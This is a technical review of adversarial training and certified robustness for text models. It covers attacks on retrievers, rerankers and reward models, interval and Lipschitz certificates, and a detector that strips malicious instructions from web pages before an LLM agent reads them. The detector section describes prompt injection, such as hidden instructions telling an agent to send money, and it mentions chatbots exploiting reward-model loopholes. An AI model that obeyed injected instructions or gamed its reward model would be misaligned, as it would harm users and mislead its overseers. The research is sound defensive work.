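After 2021, much of the work on adversarial training moved from classifiers to chatbots. According to Tamber and colleagues, one group trained chatbots against GCG prompts in 2024, and another extended training on embedding shifts to chatbots the same year. Training on these shifts often helped against several families of attack but made the chatbots less useful. A 2025 method called MixAT combined the shifts with paraphrased attacks. Researchers rarely tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others, a question Tamber and colleagues take up.

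They study three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever compares a search query with every passage in a collection. A reranker then scores the query together with each of the best candidates and sorts them again. A reward model grades answers, and developers use the grades to train chatbots. None of these models assigns a label from a fixed list, but it is easy to check whether one has been fooled, because it ranks a bad text above a good one.

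The retriever is a version of BERT-base, the reranker is Qwen3-0.6B and the reward model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Write $u(x)$ for the score of text $x$. The ordinary loss is

$$J=-\log\frac{e^{u(x^+)/T}}{e^{u(x^+)/T}+\sum_i e^{u(x_i^-)/T}},$$

where $x^+$ is the good text, the $x_i^-$ are the bad ones and $T$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. The loss is small when the good text scores well above the rest.

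Tamber and colleagues call their embedding training PGD, but it takes only one gradient step from a random starting shift, so it is close to the method of Miyato and colleagues. The shift applies to every token in the batch, including those in the query.

HotFlip training makes one real token swap, chosen by gradient, to produce an edited text $\tilde x$. It then adds the penalty

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;u(\tilde x)-u(x)\big)^2$$

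to the ordinary loss. If the swap raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the swap lowers the score, there is no penalty, since an attacker would gain nothing from it. Paraphrase training has a language model rewrite each text and adds $w\,(u(x')-u(x))^2$ for the paraphrase $x'$, which punishes a change of score in either direction.

The attacker takes an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer and edits it until it wins. Besides HotFlip swaps, the attacker can use scrambling, which inserts, deletes and swaps characters or words, and masked-model swaps, in which ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, suggests words that fit the context. In each round, the attack tries 256 edited texts and keeps the best 16. It runs for up to 512 rounds, so it can try about 131,000 texts.

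These edits do not have to preserve meaning. In one example, the query is "is caffeine an narcotic" and the passage is about trees. Forty HotFlip swaps moved the passage to the top of the retriever's list but turned half of it into gibberish. Masked-model swaps needed 113 edits and produced a more readable passage that mentions rats craving coffee. The passage still doesn't answer the query, so ranking it first is an error, but it is not a rewording of the original. The attack tests resistance to word-by-word changes in general, few of which preserve meaning.

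The table gives the average number of rounds the attacker needed. Each round adds one edit, and a failed attack counts as 512 rounds. Higher numbers are better for the defender.

| Model and attack | No adversarial training | Embedding shifts | HotFlip training | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, scrambling | 62.7 | 80.2 | 66.4 | 62.0 |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 16.1 |
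| Retriever, masked-model swaps | 33.9 | 36.2 | 35.2 | 34.1 |
| Reranker, scrambling | 122 | 168 | 202 | 114 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 61.8 | 76.2 | 178 | 55.4 |
| Reranker, masked-model swaps | 87.6 | 90.9 | 111 | 87.5 |
| Reward model, scrambling | 97.9 | 148 | 226 | 128 |
| Reward model, HotFlip | 93.8 | 123 | 258 | 118 |
| Reward model, masked-model swaps | 48.6 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 61.3 |

Training on embedding shifts helped in all nine rows, by 4% to 51%, so some of the protection carries over to real text. HotFlip training did better in seven of the nine rows, but on the retriever, embedding shifts did better against scrambling and masked-model swaps.

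HotFlip training has an unfair advantage in the rows where the attacker also uses HotFlip, since the model has trained against the same method. The masked-model rows are a fairer comparison because neither kind of training used those swaps, and the gap is smaller in them. On the reward model, training on embedding shifts added 17 edits and HotFlip training added 28. On the reranker, however, training on embedding shifts added only 3, while HotFlip training added 23.

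It's a little surprising that the shifts helped at all. The radius for the retriever in this table was $2^{-8}$, or about 0.004, and the average distance between two words in BERT-base is about 380 times that. The retriever was trained further, so its distances will differ somewhat, but the ball around each word almost certainly contained no other word. The flattening of the output near each word must have extended, more weakly, to words further away.

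A larger radius did not reliably add much more robustness. The researchers tried three strengths for each method. The table uses the medium one, chosen because it gave the lowest loss on unaltered text, so they did not tune any method for robustness. At the strongest setting, the reward model's average against HotFlip rose from 123 edits to 132 with embedding shifts, and from 258 to 382 with HotFlip training. The retriever benefited more from a larger radius, rising from 17.4 to 21.8, which put embedding shifts level with HotFlip training. But at that radius the retriever scored only 42.5 on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, compared with 51.6 for the base model.

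Medium shifts slightly increased robustness and, as in the GLUE experiments, also improved performance on unaltered text. They gave the lowest loss of any single method on both the retriever and the reranker, and raised the reranker's average score across search benchmarks from 61.5 to 62.2.

That robustness is small in absolute terms. HotFlip still succeeded every time against the retriever trained on shifts, and needed only 17 edits instead of 16. For the reward model, training on shifts lowered the success rate only from 95.3% to 92.7%, while HotFlip training lowered it to 68.3%. Tamber and colleagues warn against reading such rates as proof that training is useless, because they deliberately gave the attacker a large budget. That's fair, and the number of edits matters when the attacker has to keep a text readable, but none of these models is safe from an attacker who is willing to keep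 editing.

In the same study, the defence would have looked much stronger if the researchers had tested it only with a smaller attack budget. They trained a retriever heavily against scrambling, then attacked it with 8 candidates kept per round, 8 edits of each, and at most 128 rounds. The attack succeeded 9.3% of the time, down from 72.2% against the retriever without that training. With the full budget, it succeeded against the trained retriever 78.0% of the time.

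### Inserted sentences and whole new texts

An attacker can also add to a text without changing its existing words. Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer and counted the attack as a success if the score rose at all. In one of their examples, an advertisement for a health product raised the score of a passage about a painkiller. For retrievers and rerankers, they also inserted the search query into an irrelevant passage to see whether the passage would then rank first.

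Training against word changes did little to stop inserted sentences from raising a reranker's score. Inserted sentences raised the score 21.1% of the time without adversarial training, 20.1% after training on embedding shifts and 21.8% after HotFlip training. Training on texts with inserted sentences cut the rate to 0.2%. Training on larger embedding shifts sometimes made the reranker more vulnerable. At the strongest setting, it ranked a passage with an inserted query first 4.9% of the time, up from 3.1% with no adversarial training.

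An inserted sentence adds new words and changes the context of everything around it, while a small embedding shift or a token swap leaves the text the same length and almost all of it in place. The model has to learn to ignore the added text, and training on shifts or swaps doesn't teach it to do that.

In the opposite direction, training on inserted text gave uneven protection against HotFlip swaps. The reranker became slightly easier to fool, with the number of edits needed falling from 61.8 to 52.4. For the reward model, the number rose from 93.8 to 142, a bigger gain than it got from training on embedding shifts. Nothing obvious about the two models predicts this difference, so anyone working with a new model will have to measure whether protection transfers.

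Paraphrase training did little in most cases. It left the retriever unchanged and made the reranker slightly worse against scrambling and HotFlip. At medium strength, it helped the reward model nearly as much as embedding shifts did, but the benefit against HotFlip disappeared when the researchers increased the weight on the paraphrase loss. Because stronger training did not steadily increase protection, they left paraphrases out when they combined the other methods.

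The combined model is trained on embedding shifts and on scrambled, swapped and inserted text. For the reward model, this training raised the average number of HotFlip swaps to 272 and cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%, but masked-model swaps still succeeded 97% of the time.

The study also tests an attacker that writes whole texts instead of editing them. The attacker is a chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model, which pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had combined adversarial training. A separate language model preferred the second chatbot's answers 46.3% of the time and the first's 42.6% of the time, with the rest tied. This advantage is small but statistically significant. The second chatbot had also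 drifted less from its starting point, which is consistent with it finding fewer loopholes in the reward model. Because its reward model had all four kinds of training, the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from embedding shifts.

### A detector trained on shifted sentence vectors

A detector of malicious instructions must handle attackers who can rewrite whole sentences. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents one for language-model agents, which act for a user by calling tools such as email or a bank's payment system. An attacker might hide an instruction to send money to the attacker's account in a web page the agent will read. The detector labels each sentence of the page as benign or malicious and deletes the malicious ones before the agent sees them.

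The detector works on vectors for whole sentences. An encoder $\phi$, the publicly available jina-embeddings-v3, turns any piece of text into 1,024 numbers. For sentence $t$ in document $D$, which the agent fetched in response to the user's request $q$, the detector computes

$$v=\Big(\phi(t),\;\;\phi(q,D)-\phi(q,D\setminus t)\Big).$$

The first half of the 2,048 numbers represents the sentence by itself. The second half represents how the sentence changes the vector of the whole request and document, so "send the payment today" can look normal in one document and out of place in another. A small neural network with two hidden layers turns these numbers into a probability that the sentence is malicious. Training changes only this network, not the encoder.

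Liu and colleagues trained it further in two ways. In the cheaper one, they shift the vector $v$ of each malicious sentence so that it looks more benign to the network, and train the network to keep calling it malicious. Each of the 2,048 numbers can move by at most $\epsilon$, which is a quarter of the average size of the numbers in its half of the vector. A random starting shift $\eta$ and one step along the sign of the gradient give

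$$\bar v=v+\Pi_\epsilon\big(\eta+1.25\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J)\big),$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts off anything beyond $\pm\epsilon$. The other way uses real text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, rewrites each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles, and the researchers put the rewrites back into their documents and encode them as usual. They generate all the rewrites once, before this second round of training, without checking which ones fool the detector.

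In both cases the total loss is $\alpha J_{\text{altered}}+(1-\alpha)J_{\text{original}}$, so a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the altered examples.

In the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites an instruction over six rounds, and in each round it receives feedback on whether the last version worked on the defended agent. This attack is adaptive, meaning that it adjusts to the particular defence, and black-box, meaning that the attacker has no access to weights or probabilities. PIGuard, an earlier detector, stopped every attack in a fixed set on the AgentDojo benchmark, but 26.7% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

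The new detector did well even without adversarial training. The adaptive attack succeeded 52.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 8.0% of the time with the detector in place. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with longer tasks and tools that the detector had not seen in training, the rates were 35.1% and 8.6%. Most of the protection came from the sentence vectors and the ordinary training, so adversarial training could reduce the attack's success rate by at most another eight or nine percentage points.

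In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of tasks that the agent (GPT-4o-mini) completes when there is no attack, and the second is the percentage of adaptive attacks that succeed.

| Weight $\alpha$ | AgentDojo, shifted vectors | AgentDojo, paraphrases | AgentDyn, shifted vectors | AgentDyn, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no further training) | 57.6 / 8.0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 36.7 / 8.6 | 36.7 / 8.6 |
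| 0.001 | 58.3 / 7.6 | 58.8 / 8.1 | 27.3 / 10.7 | 27.8 / 10.4 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 / 6.6 | 57.1 / 6.6 | 26.3 / 8.1 | 26.7 / 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 / 4.2 | 50.5 / 3.8 | 24.7 / 6.9 | 26.1 / 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 / 2.1 | 41.7 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 / 1.9 | 24.6 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 1.2 |

Up to $\alpha=0.01$, the two methods perform almost identically. Training on shifted vectors protected the agent from real rewrites as well as training on real rewrites did, even though the shifted vectors may not match any sentence. At higher weights, the results differ. On AgentDojo, training on paraphrases stopped every attack at $\alpha=0.05$, which training on shifted vectors did not do at any weight, but the paraphrase-trained detector also became unusable sooner. Stopping every attack reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 57.6% to 41.7%. Liu and colleagues call this drop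 modest, but many users would consider it large.

A detector can block more attacks by deleting more sentences, so training might have helped only by making it stricter. Liu and colleagues also ran the original detector at a lower threshold, flagging a sentence at a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Averaged over the parts of AgentDojo, this reduced attack success only from 8.0% to 7.3%, while adversarial training at $\alpha=0.01$ reduced it to about 4%. On AgentDyn, the lower threshold reduced attack success to 6.9%, about the same as training did, but the agent then completed only 18.3% of its tasks instead of around 25%. Both kinds of training therefore seem to have improved the detector's handling of rewrites, beyond making it stricter.

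The AgentDyn results are still disappointing. At the smallest weight, where the altered examples count for a thousandth of the loss, the agent completed 27% of its tasks instead of 37% and was slightly easier to attack. This drop is unlikely to be a tradeoff for robustness, and the extra rounds of training alone may have caused it. A run with the same extra training but no altered examples would have tested this, but there was none. Raising the threshold to 0.75 also lowered task completion, to 23.3%, even though a higher threshold should delete fewer sentences, so small differences in task completion are not very reliable.

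Results varied between settings too. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, paraphrase training at $\alpha=0.05$ cut the attack success rate from 5.6% to zero without reducing the share of tasks the agent completed. On AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, either method at $\alpha=0.01$ cut the attack success rate only from 8.3% to 8.0%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 50% to about 40%. The training data came from a language model that had seen examples of AgentDojo's tasks but none of AgentDyn's, which may explain part of the difference.

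The two methods again gave similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. At $\alpha=0.01$ on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 10.5% to 4.4% with shifted vectors and 4.7% with paraphrases, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than before.

### Why the two studies differ on paraphrases

Paraphrase training did little in one study and worked well in the other, but the studies tested it against different attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained on paraphrases and attacked with scrambling, token swaps and inserted text, never with paraphrases. Liu and colleagues trained on one language model's rewrites and attacked with another's. The results are compatible because, in both studies, training on real text helped most when the attack resembled that text. Tamber and colleagues' reward model might well resist paraphrases after training on them.

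The training losses also differ. Tamber and colleagues had Gemma 3, a language model, produce faithful paraphrases and penalised any difference in score between the original and the paraphrase. If the two already score about the same, the penalty is close to zero and the model being trained learns little. Liu and colleagues labelled every rewrite as malicious and asked for seven styles, which covered a wide range of wordings. The network can learn from these rewrites where malicious sentences can end up, even if none of them would have fooled it.

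Whether embedding training protects against real rewordings probably depends most on which vector is shifted. Tamber and colleagues shift the embeddings of single tokens before the model has processed them, by a distance too small to reach any other word's embedding. Liu and colleagues shift the output of an encoder that has already read the whole sentence. Such encoders are built to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so a rewrite may stay near the original even if every word changes. Liu and colleagues also allow a much larger shift relative to the size of the vector. If every number in a vector changes by a quarter of the numbers' average size, a typical vector turns by up to about 14 degrees. Many rewrites plausibly fall inside a region that wide, but how many do is an open question.

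Freezing the encoder helps as well. The small network of Liu and colleagues gets its vectors from an encoder it can't change, so training can't offset the shifts by enlarging the embeddings. But freezing also limits the defence. If the encoder gives a malicious sentence and a harmless one nearly the same vector, no amount of training on top of it will let the network flag the malicious sentence without also flagging the harmless one.

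Tamber and colleagues' attacker could see the model's scores, try 131,000 texts and produce gibberish, whereas Liu and colleagues' attacker had six rounds and learned only how each attempt had turned out. Its sentence also had to both get past the detector and persuade the agent to obey it, and about half of the attacks on AgentDojo failed even with no detector. So a 4% attack success rate doesn't mean that the detector catches 96% of rewrites.

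Six rounds may also be too few. When Tamber and colleagues gave their attacker a bigger budget, its success rate against one defended retriever rose from 9% to 78%. Liu and colleagues' attacker works differently, and each of its attempts is much better chosen, so its success rate may not jump in the same way. Still, the low rates should be treated as provisional until someone runs the attack for longer.

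Neither study used a latent-space attack, which decodes text from a shifted hidden vector. Tamber and colleagues edited tokens or inserted sentences, and Liu and colleagues' attacker wrote sentences directly. Their vector training does the first half of such an attack by moving a sentence vector towards the benign side, but it doesn't decode the result into a sentence. In a full attack, the decoded sentence has to go back through the encoder, and its new vector can land well outside the region the detector trained on.

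## Proofs that bound the network's output

After adversarial training, a stronger attack might still succeed. Interval bound propagation can rule this out for a given text and a given set of allowed swaps. It passes a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, rather than a single value. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case those limits permit, no combination of allowed swaps can change the prediction.

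Two teams brought interval bound propagation from image research to text in 2019. Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in a text, while *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limited the number of changes.

### From synonym sets to a certificate

The proof needs a fixed list of substitutes for each word. Jia and colleagues take a word's nearest neighbours in a "counter-fitted" embedding space, adjusted to keep antonyms far apart. They compute the list from the original sentence and allow only one swap per position. In the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, each swap affects which swaps are allowed next, so a word can drift from its original meaning and the allowed set is hard to define.

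The next step is to draw a box around the embeddings of each word and its substitutes. If $v(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of word $w$, the limits at position $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}}v(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}}v(w)_j.$$

Each layer then turns limits on its inputs into limits on its outputs. Most layers compute weighted sums, $z=b+\sum_j a_jx_j$. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

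$$\ell_z=b+\sum_{a_j>0}a_j\ell_j+\sum_{a_j<0}a_ju_j.$$

Swapping $\ell$ and $u$ on the right gives the upper limit. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), applying the function to both limits gives the new limits.

Take a toy classifier that gives each word a score, adds up the scores, subtracts 0.3 and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. A text has two words. Depending on the synonym, the first scores between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second between 0.4 and 0.9. The output lies in

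$$[\,0.1+0.4-0.3,\;\;0.3+0.9-0.3\,]=[0.2,\,0.9].$$

The whole range is above zero, which certifies the label "positive". If the classifier subtracted 0.6 instead, the range would be $[-0.1,0.6]$ and the proof would fail. That failure would be correct, because an attacker could change the label by picking the lowest-scoring synonym of each word.

With several labels, the proof compares the lowest possible score of the correct label $y$ with the highest possible score of every other label. The margin

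$$m=\ell_y-\max_{k\ne y}u_k$$

must be positive.

### Why the limits are too wide

Suppose a hidden number $x$ lies in $[0,0.5]$ and a later layer computes $x-x$, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of $x$ as if they could take different values, so it computes a lower bound of $0-0.5$ and an upper bound of $0.5-0$, giving $[-0.5,0.5]$. If the network then adds 0.2 and outputs the sign of the sum, the sum is always 0.2, but the computed range is $[-0.3,0.7]$. This range includes both positive and negative values, so it doesn't certify the sign.

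This happens constantly in real networks because many hidden values depend on the same word, and the next layer adds some of them and subtracts others.

The useless space in the box, which Dong and colleagues criticise, also widens the limits. If a word is at $(0,1)$ and its only synonym is at $(1,0)$, the coordinates sum to 1 for both words. But the box also contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the computed range for the sum is $[0,2]$.

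Limits that are too wide never produce a false certificate, but the overestimate grows with each layer. For a network with ordinary training, the limits are usually too wide to prove anything.

### Training the network to be provable

Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its limits narrow. The upper limit on the loss, $J_{\text{worst}}$, comes out of the same calculation, and it has a gradient like any other output. Training minimises

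$$(1-\kappa)\,J+\kappa\,J_{\text{worst}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the worst case. Each pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as usual.

The boxes start at zero width and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 points. The network also has an extra trainable layer that transforms each word's GloVe vector before the box goes around it, so training can move synonyms into positions that a box fits tightly. Without that layer, certified accuracy on held-out IMDB reviews never got above 52.2%, barely better than the roughly 50% scored by a classifier that always answers "positive" and is therefore perfectly robust.

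The table gives the percentages for networks of several designs. SNLI is the task of judging how one sentence relates to another.

| Task and network | Certified, normal training | Certified, trained for the bound | Under attack, trained for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 0.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| IMDB, recurrent (LSTM) | 0.0 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
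| SNLI, summed word vectors | 2.3 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| SNLI, attention between the sentences | 1.4 | 72.4 | 73.7 |

The last two columns differ by at most 2.3 points, so the true robust accuracy of these networks is known to within that margin. The recurrent network does worst, probably because it processes the words one at a time and the bounds widen as it goes.

When the attack fooled the convolutional network, the network had usually given the correct label a low probability even before the attack. That probability was above 70% in only 14% of successful attacks, compared with 92% for the normally trained network. Successful attacks now changed only a couple of words, and longer chains of swaps no longer helped the attacker.

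Training a network this way lowers its accuracy on unaltered text. The convolutional network lost 8 points on IMDB, and the simpler SNLI network fell from 83% to 79%. The convolutional network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower share than the normal network got right on unseen reviews, so the problem is not overfitting. Making the network wider or deeper didn't help either. The training objective seems to rule out many of the calculations that an accurate classifier would use.

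The loss of clean accuracy can be much larger on other tasks. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) trained networks this way on Yahoo! Answers. Clean accuracy fell from 72.6% to 63.1% for a convolutional network and from 74.7% to 54.3% for a bidirectional recurrent network.

### A limited number of changes

Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who can make at most $\delta$ changes, such as three typos. A box fits this limit poorly because it has to allow a change at every position, so it also contains the text in which every character is changed.

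They use a simplex instead, a shape with one corner for the original text and one for each possible single change. Let $s$ be the embeddings of the original text joined end to end, and $p_m$ those of the text after single change $m$. The corners are

$$s\quad\text{and}\quad s+\delta\,(p_m-s)\ \text{ for every } m.$$

A text with $\delta$ changes at different positions is the average of $\delta$ of these corners, so it lies inside the simplex. For a text with fewer changes, the remaining weight goes to $s$. Suppose each of ten words has a synonym that lowers a score by 0.1. The box allows a total drop of 1.0, but with $\delta=3$, no corner of the simplex lowers the score by more than 0.3, which is the most that three swaps can lower it. The first layer processes each corner separately, and later layers use ordinary interval bounds.

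The allowed sets in these experiments were small enough to check every text, so the results are exact, which is rare in this field. A typo could only replace a character with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard, and the longest film-review sentence had 1,436,026 versions with up to three typos. The table compares the exact results with accuracy under HotFlip, in percent. The attacker could make three changes to a film review and two to an AG News article, which the classifier sorts by topic.

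| Data and training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | Right on every allowed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos: normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Film reviews, typos: adversarial (HotFlip) | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Film reviews, typos: for the bound | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews, synonyms: normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Film reviews, synonyms: adversarial (HotFlip) | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
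| Film reviews, synonyms: for the bound | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| News, typos: normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| News, typos: adversarial (HotFlip) | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| News, typos: for the bound | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The second row is a good argument for proofs. After adversarial training, the network looked about 75% robust to typos under HotFlip, the attack it had trained against, but the true figure was 26%. One typo HotFlip missed changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which switched the label from negative to positive.

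The case for training on the bound is weaker for synonyms. It beat adversarial training by only 1.9 points and lost 3.3 points on unaltered text. The largest set of allowed texts had 5,136 entries, and a decent attack can check most of the texts that matter in a set that size. Proofs have a larger advantage when an attack has more texts to search.

Huang and colleagues could also certify up to 33.2% more examples, even for a normally trained network, by switching from GloVe to counter-fitted embeddings. Synonyms are closer together in these embeddings, which makes the simplex smaller.

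### What attention adds

A transformer such as BERT updates each token's hidden state through attention. It computes three vectors for each token $i$, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the new vector for token $i$ is

$$o_i=\sum_j p_{ij}v_j,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_l\exp(q_i\cdot k_l)}.$$

The second formula is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

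An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain values by each other. The proof has to bound these products twice, once for the scores and again for the weighted sum. Each token's output also depends on every other token, so swapping one word widens the bounds for the whole text.

Interval arithmetic can handle both products and softmax. For a product, it multiplies the four combinations of upper and lower limits and keeps the smallest and largest results. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. Jia and colleagues used these rules to certify their single attention layer.

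But the limits are wide. Suppose a token attends to two tokens whose scores both lie in $[-0.7,0.7]$. Each weight then lies between about 0.2 and 0.8. If both values are 1, the output is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it gives a range from 0.4 to 1.6.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification algorithm for transformers, with much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. It uses linear relaxation, which bounds each hidden value above and below by linear functions of earlier values. The bounds are tighter because these functions keep $x$ as a variable, so $x-x$ cancels to 0.

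A product isn't linear, so the proof encloses it between two planes. If $x\ge a$ and $y\ge c$, then $(x-a)(y-c)\ge0$, and multiplying out gives

$$xy\;\ge\;cx+ay-ac.$$

An upper plane follows in the same way. For $x$ and $y$ both in $[1,2]$, two valid planes are

$$x+y-1\;\le\;xy\;\le\;x+2y-2.$$

If the network then computes $xy-x$, intervals give $[1,4]-[1,2]=[-1,3]$. With the planes, $x$ cancels and the result lies between $y-1$ and $2y-2$, and so in $[0,2]$, which is the true range. Planes do not usually give the exact range, but they keep some of the relationships between variables that intervals discard.

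Verifiers also need planes to bound the softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds and reports higher verification precision on three attention networks that classify handwritten digits and on a transformer that classifies film reviews. In those tests, the attacker can change each input number by a limited amount rather than swap words. As with the balls used in adversarial training, such a proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding falls within those limits.

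Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared causes. A zonotope writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between $-1$ and $1$. In the same example,

$$x=1.5+0.5e_1,\qquad y=1.5+0.5e_2.$$

Their product contains $0.25\,e_1e_2$, which doesn't fit the format, so the method replaces $e_1e_2$ with a new noise term $e_3$. Subtracting $x$ leaves

$$xy-x=0.75+0.25e_1+0.75e_2+0.25e_3,$$

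which lies in $[-0.5,2]$. This is better than intervals and, in this case, worse than planes.

Every such product adds a noise term, and attention computes products for every pair of tokens in every layer. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes an earlier verifier that reduces the number of noise terms to save time and uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1 to gain precision. The paper instead looks for the smallest input change that alters the transformer's answer. Finding it would determine how robust the model is at a given input, whereas a bound that fails to prove robustness doesn't show whether the model is robust there.

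### Insertions and deletions

A box or simplex around the embeddings assumes that the altered text has the same length as the original. If an attacker inserts one character at the start, every later character shifts by one, so the text differs from the original at almost every position. *Abstractive Recursive Certification*, a 2021 method, builds boxes for a wider range of edits and passes them through LSTMs, but Bouri and Saoud report that it becomes much less effective beyond two word substitutions.

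Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measure the change differently. The Levenshtein distance $d(x,x')$ is the smallest number of character replacements, insertions and deletions that turns $x$ into $x'$. Let $g(x)$ be the gap between the score of the predicted label and the next highest score. If the network guarantees that

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le K\,d(x,x'),$$

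then $K$ is a Lipschitz constant, and the prediction cannot change while $d(x,x')<g(x)/K$. With $K=1$ and a gap of 2.4, the text is safe against any two edits, but there is no guarantee for three.

The main task is to find $K$, the Lipschitz constant. Inside the network a text is a sequence of vectors, so the method uses a version of edit distance that lines up two sequences of vectors and adds a penalty for each vector left unmatched. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains how the constant is limited during training. The network divides each layer's output by that layer's own Lipschitz constant, so the constant of the whole network is at most 1. One forward pass gives both the prediction and the number of edits it can withstand.

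On AG News, a convolutional classifier trained this way had a certified accuracy of 38.80% against one edit and 13.93% against two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that the method is four orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones.

These numbers are lower than the 87.1% that Huang and colleagues reached on the same dataset with two typos, but they cover a much larger set of possible edits. With one fixed replacement per character, the longest news article had 721 versions with a single typo. If any of 70 characters can be substituted or inserted anywhere, a 200-character text has about 28,000 versions one edit away. The certificate against arbitrary edits is therefore harder to obtain and more valuable. Even so, an attacker who can rewrite a sentence can make many more than two edits.

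### Limits on slope and curvature

A Lipschitz constant sums up a network's sensitivity in one number. The Growth Bound Matrix of Bouri and Saoud has a separate limit for each pair of input and output. If $F_i$ is the $i$-th output of a layer and $x_j$ its $j$-th input, the matrix $M$ must satisfy

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right|\le M_{ij}\quad\text{for every possible input } x.$$

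By the mean value theorem, a shift $r$ of the input then changes the output by at most

$$|F_i(x+r)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_jM_{ij}|r_j|.$$

If an output can change by at most 0.5 per unit change in the first input and 2 per unit change in the second, then shifting those inputs by 0.2 and 0.1 changes the output by at most $0.5\times0.2+2\times0.1=0.3$.

Training adds the sum of all the entries of $M$ to the loss. This needs no synonym list, and an epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds for a recurrent network, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation. The sum of the entries fell from 96.5 to 45.3 for that network and from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional one. Bouri and Saoud also derive the matrix for S4, a state space model, which processes text one word at a time with mostly linear updates.

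The claim that this certifies the classifier needs more scepticism. The abstract inequality is sound, but the recurrent version covers only the last step in each reading direction. It limits how much the final hidden state can change in response to the last word read and the previous hidden state, but not how much an earlier swap could have changed that previous state. For BERT, the researchers freeze the pre-trained model and derive no limits for its layers, so nothing bounds how far a swap can shift the vectors passed to the network on top.

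The "84.3% certified robust accuracy" that the paper reports on IMDB is a convolutional network's accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches over combinations of word swaps. The results include no certified accuracy. The same network scored 76.3% under another attack, PWWS, so certified accuracy against the swaps of both attacks could not have exceeded 76.3%.

The method looks useful as an empirical defence. On IMDB, it beat the best of four other defences by 0.4 to 2.6 points under PWWS and Alzantot's attack, and by more than 8 points under PSO, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 90.6% with the method, compared with 10.3% for ordinary training and 29.0% for FreeLB. TextFooler lowered the method's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which is remarkable for a penalty on a network's slopes and needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack.

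The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, by Bouri and colleagues, adds a limit on curvature. Its entries $T_{ijk}$ bound the second derivatives of $F_i$, and the new inequality is

$$|F_i(x+r)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_jM_{ij}|r_j|+\frac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|r_j||r_k|.$$

This can't give tighter certified robustness for the same $M$, although they say it does, because the first sum is already a valid limit and the second is never negative. A real improvement would use the slope at $x$ in the first sum, since that slope can be much smaller than the worst slope anywhere. Penalising curvature might still make a network harder to attack, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

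The tensor covers LSTMs and convolutional networks with the smooth tanh activation. With the more common ReLU, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty has nothing to reduce.

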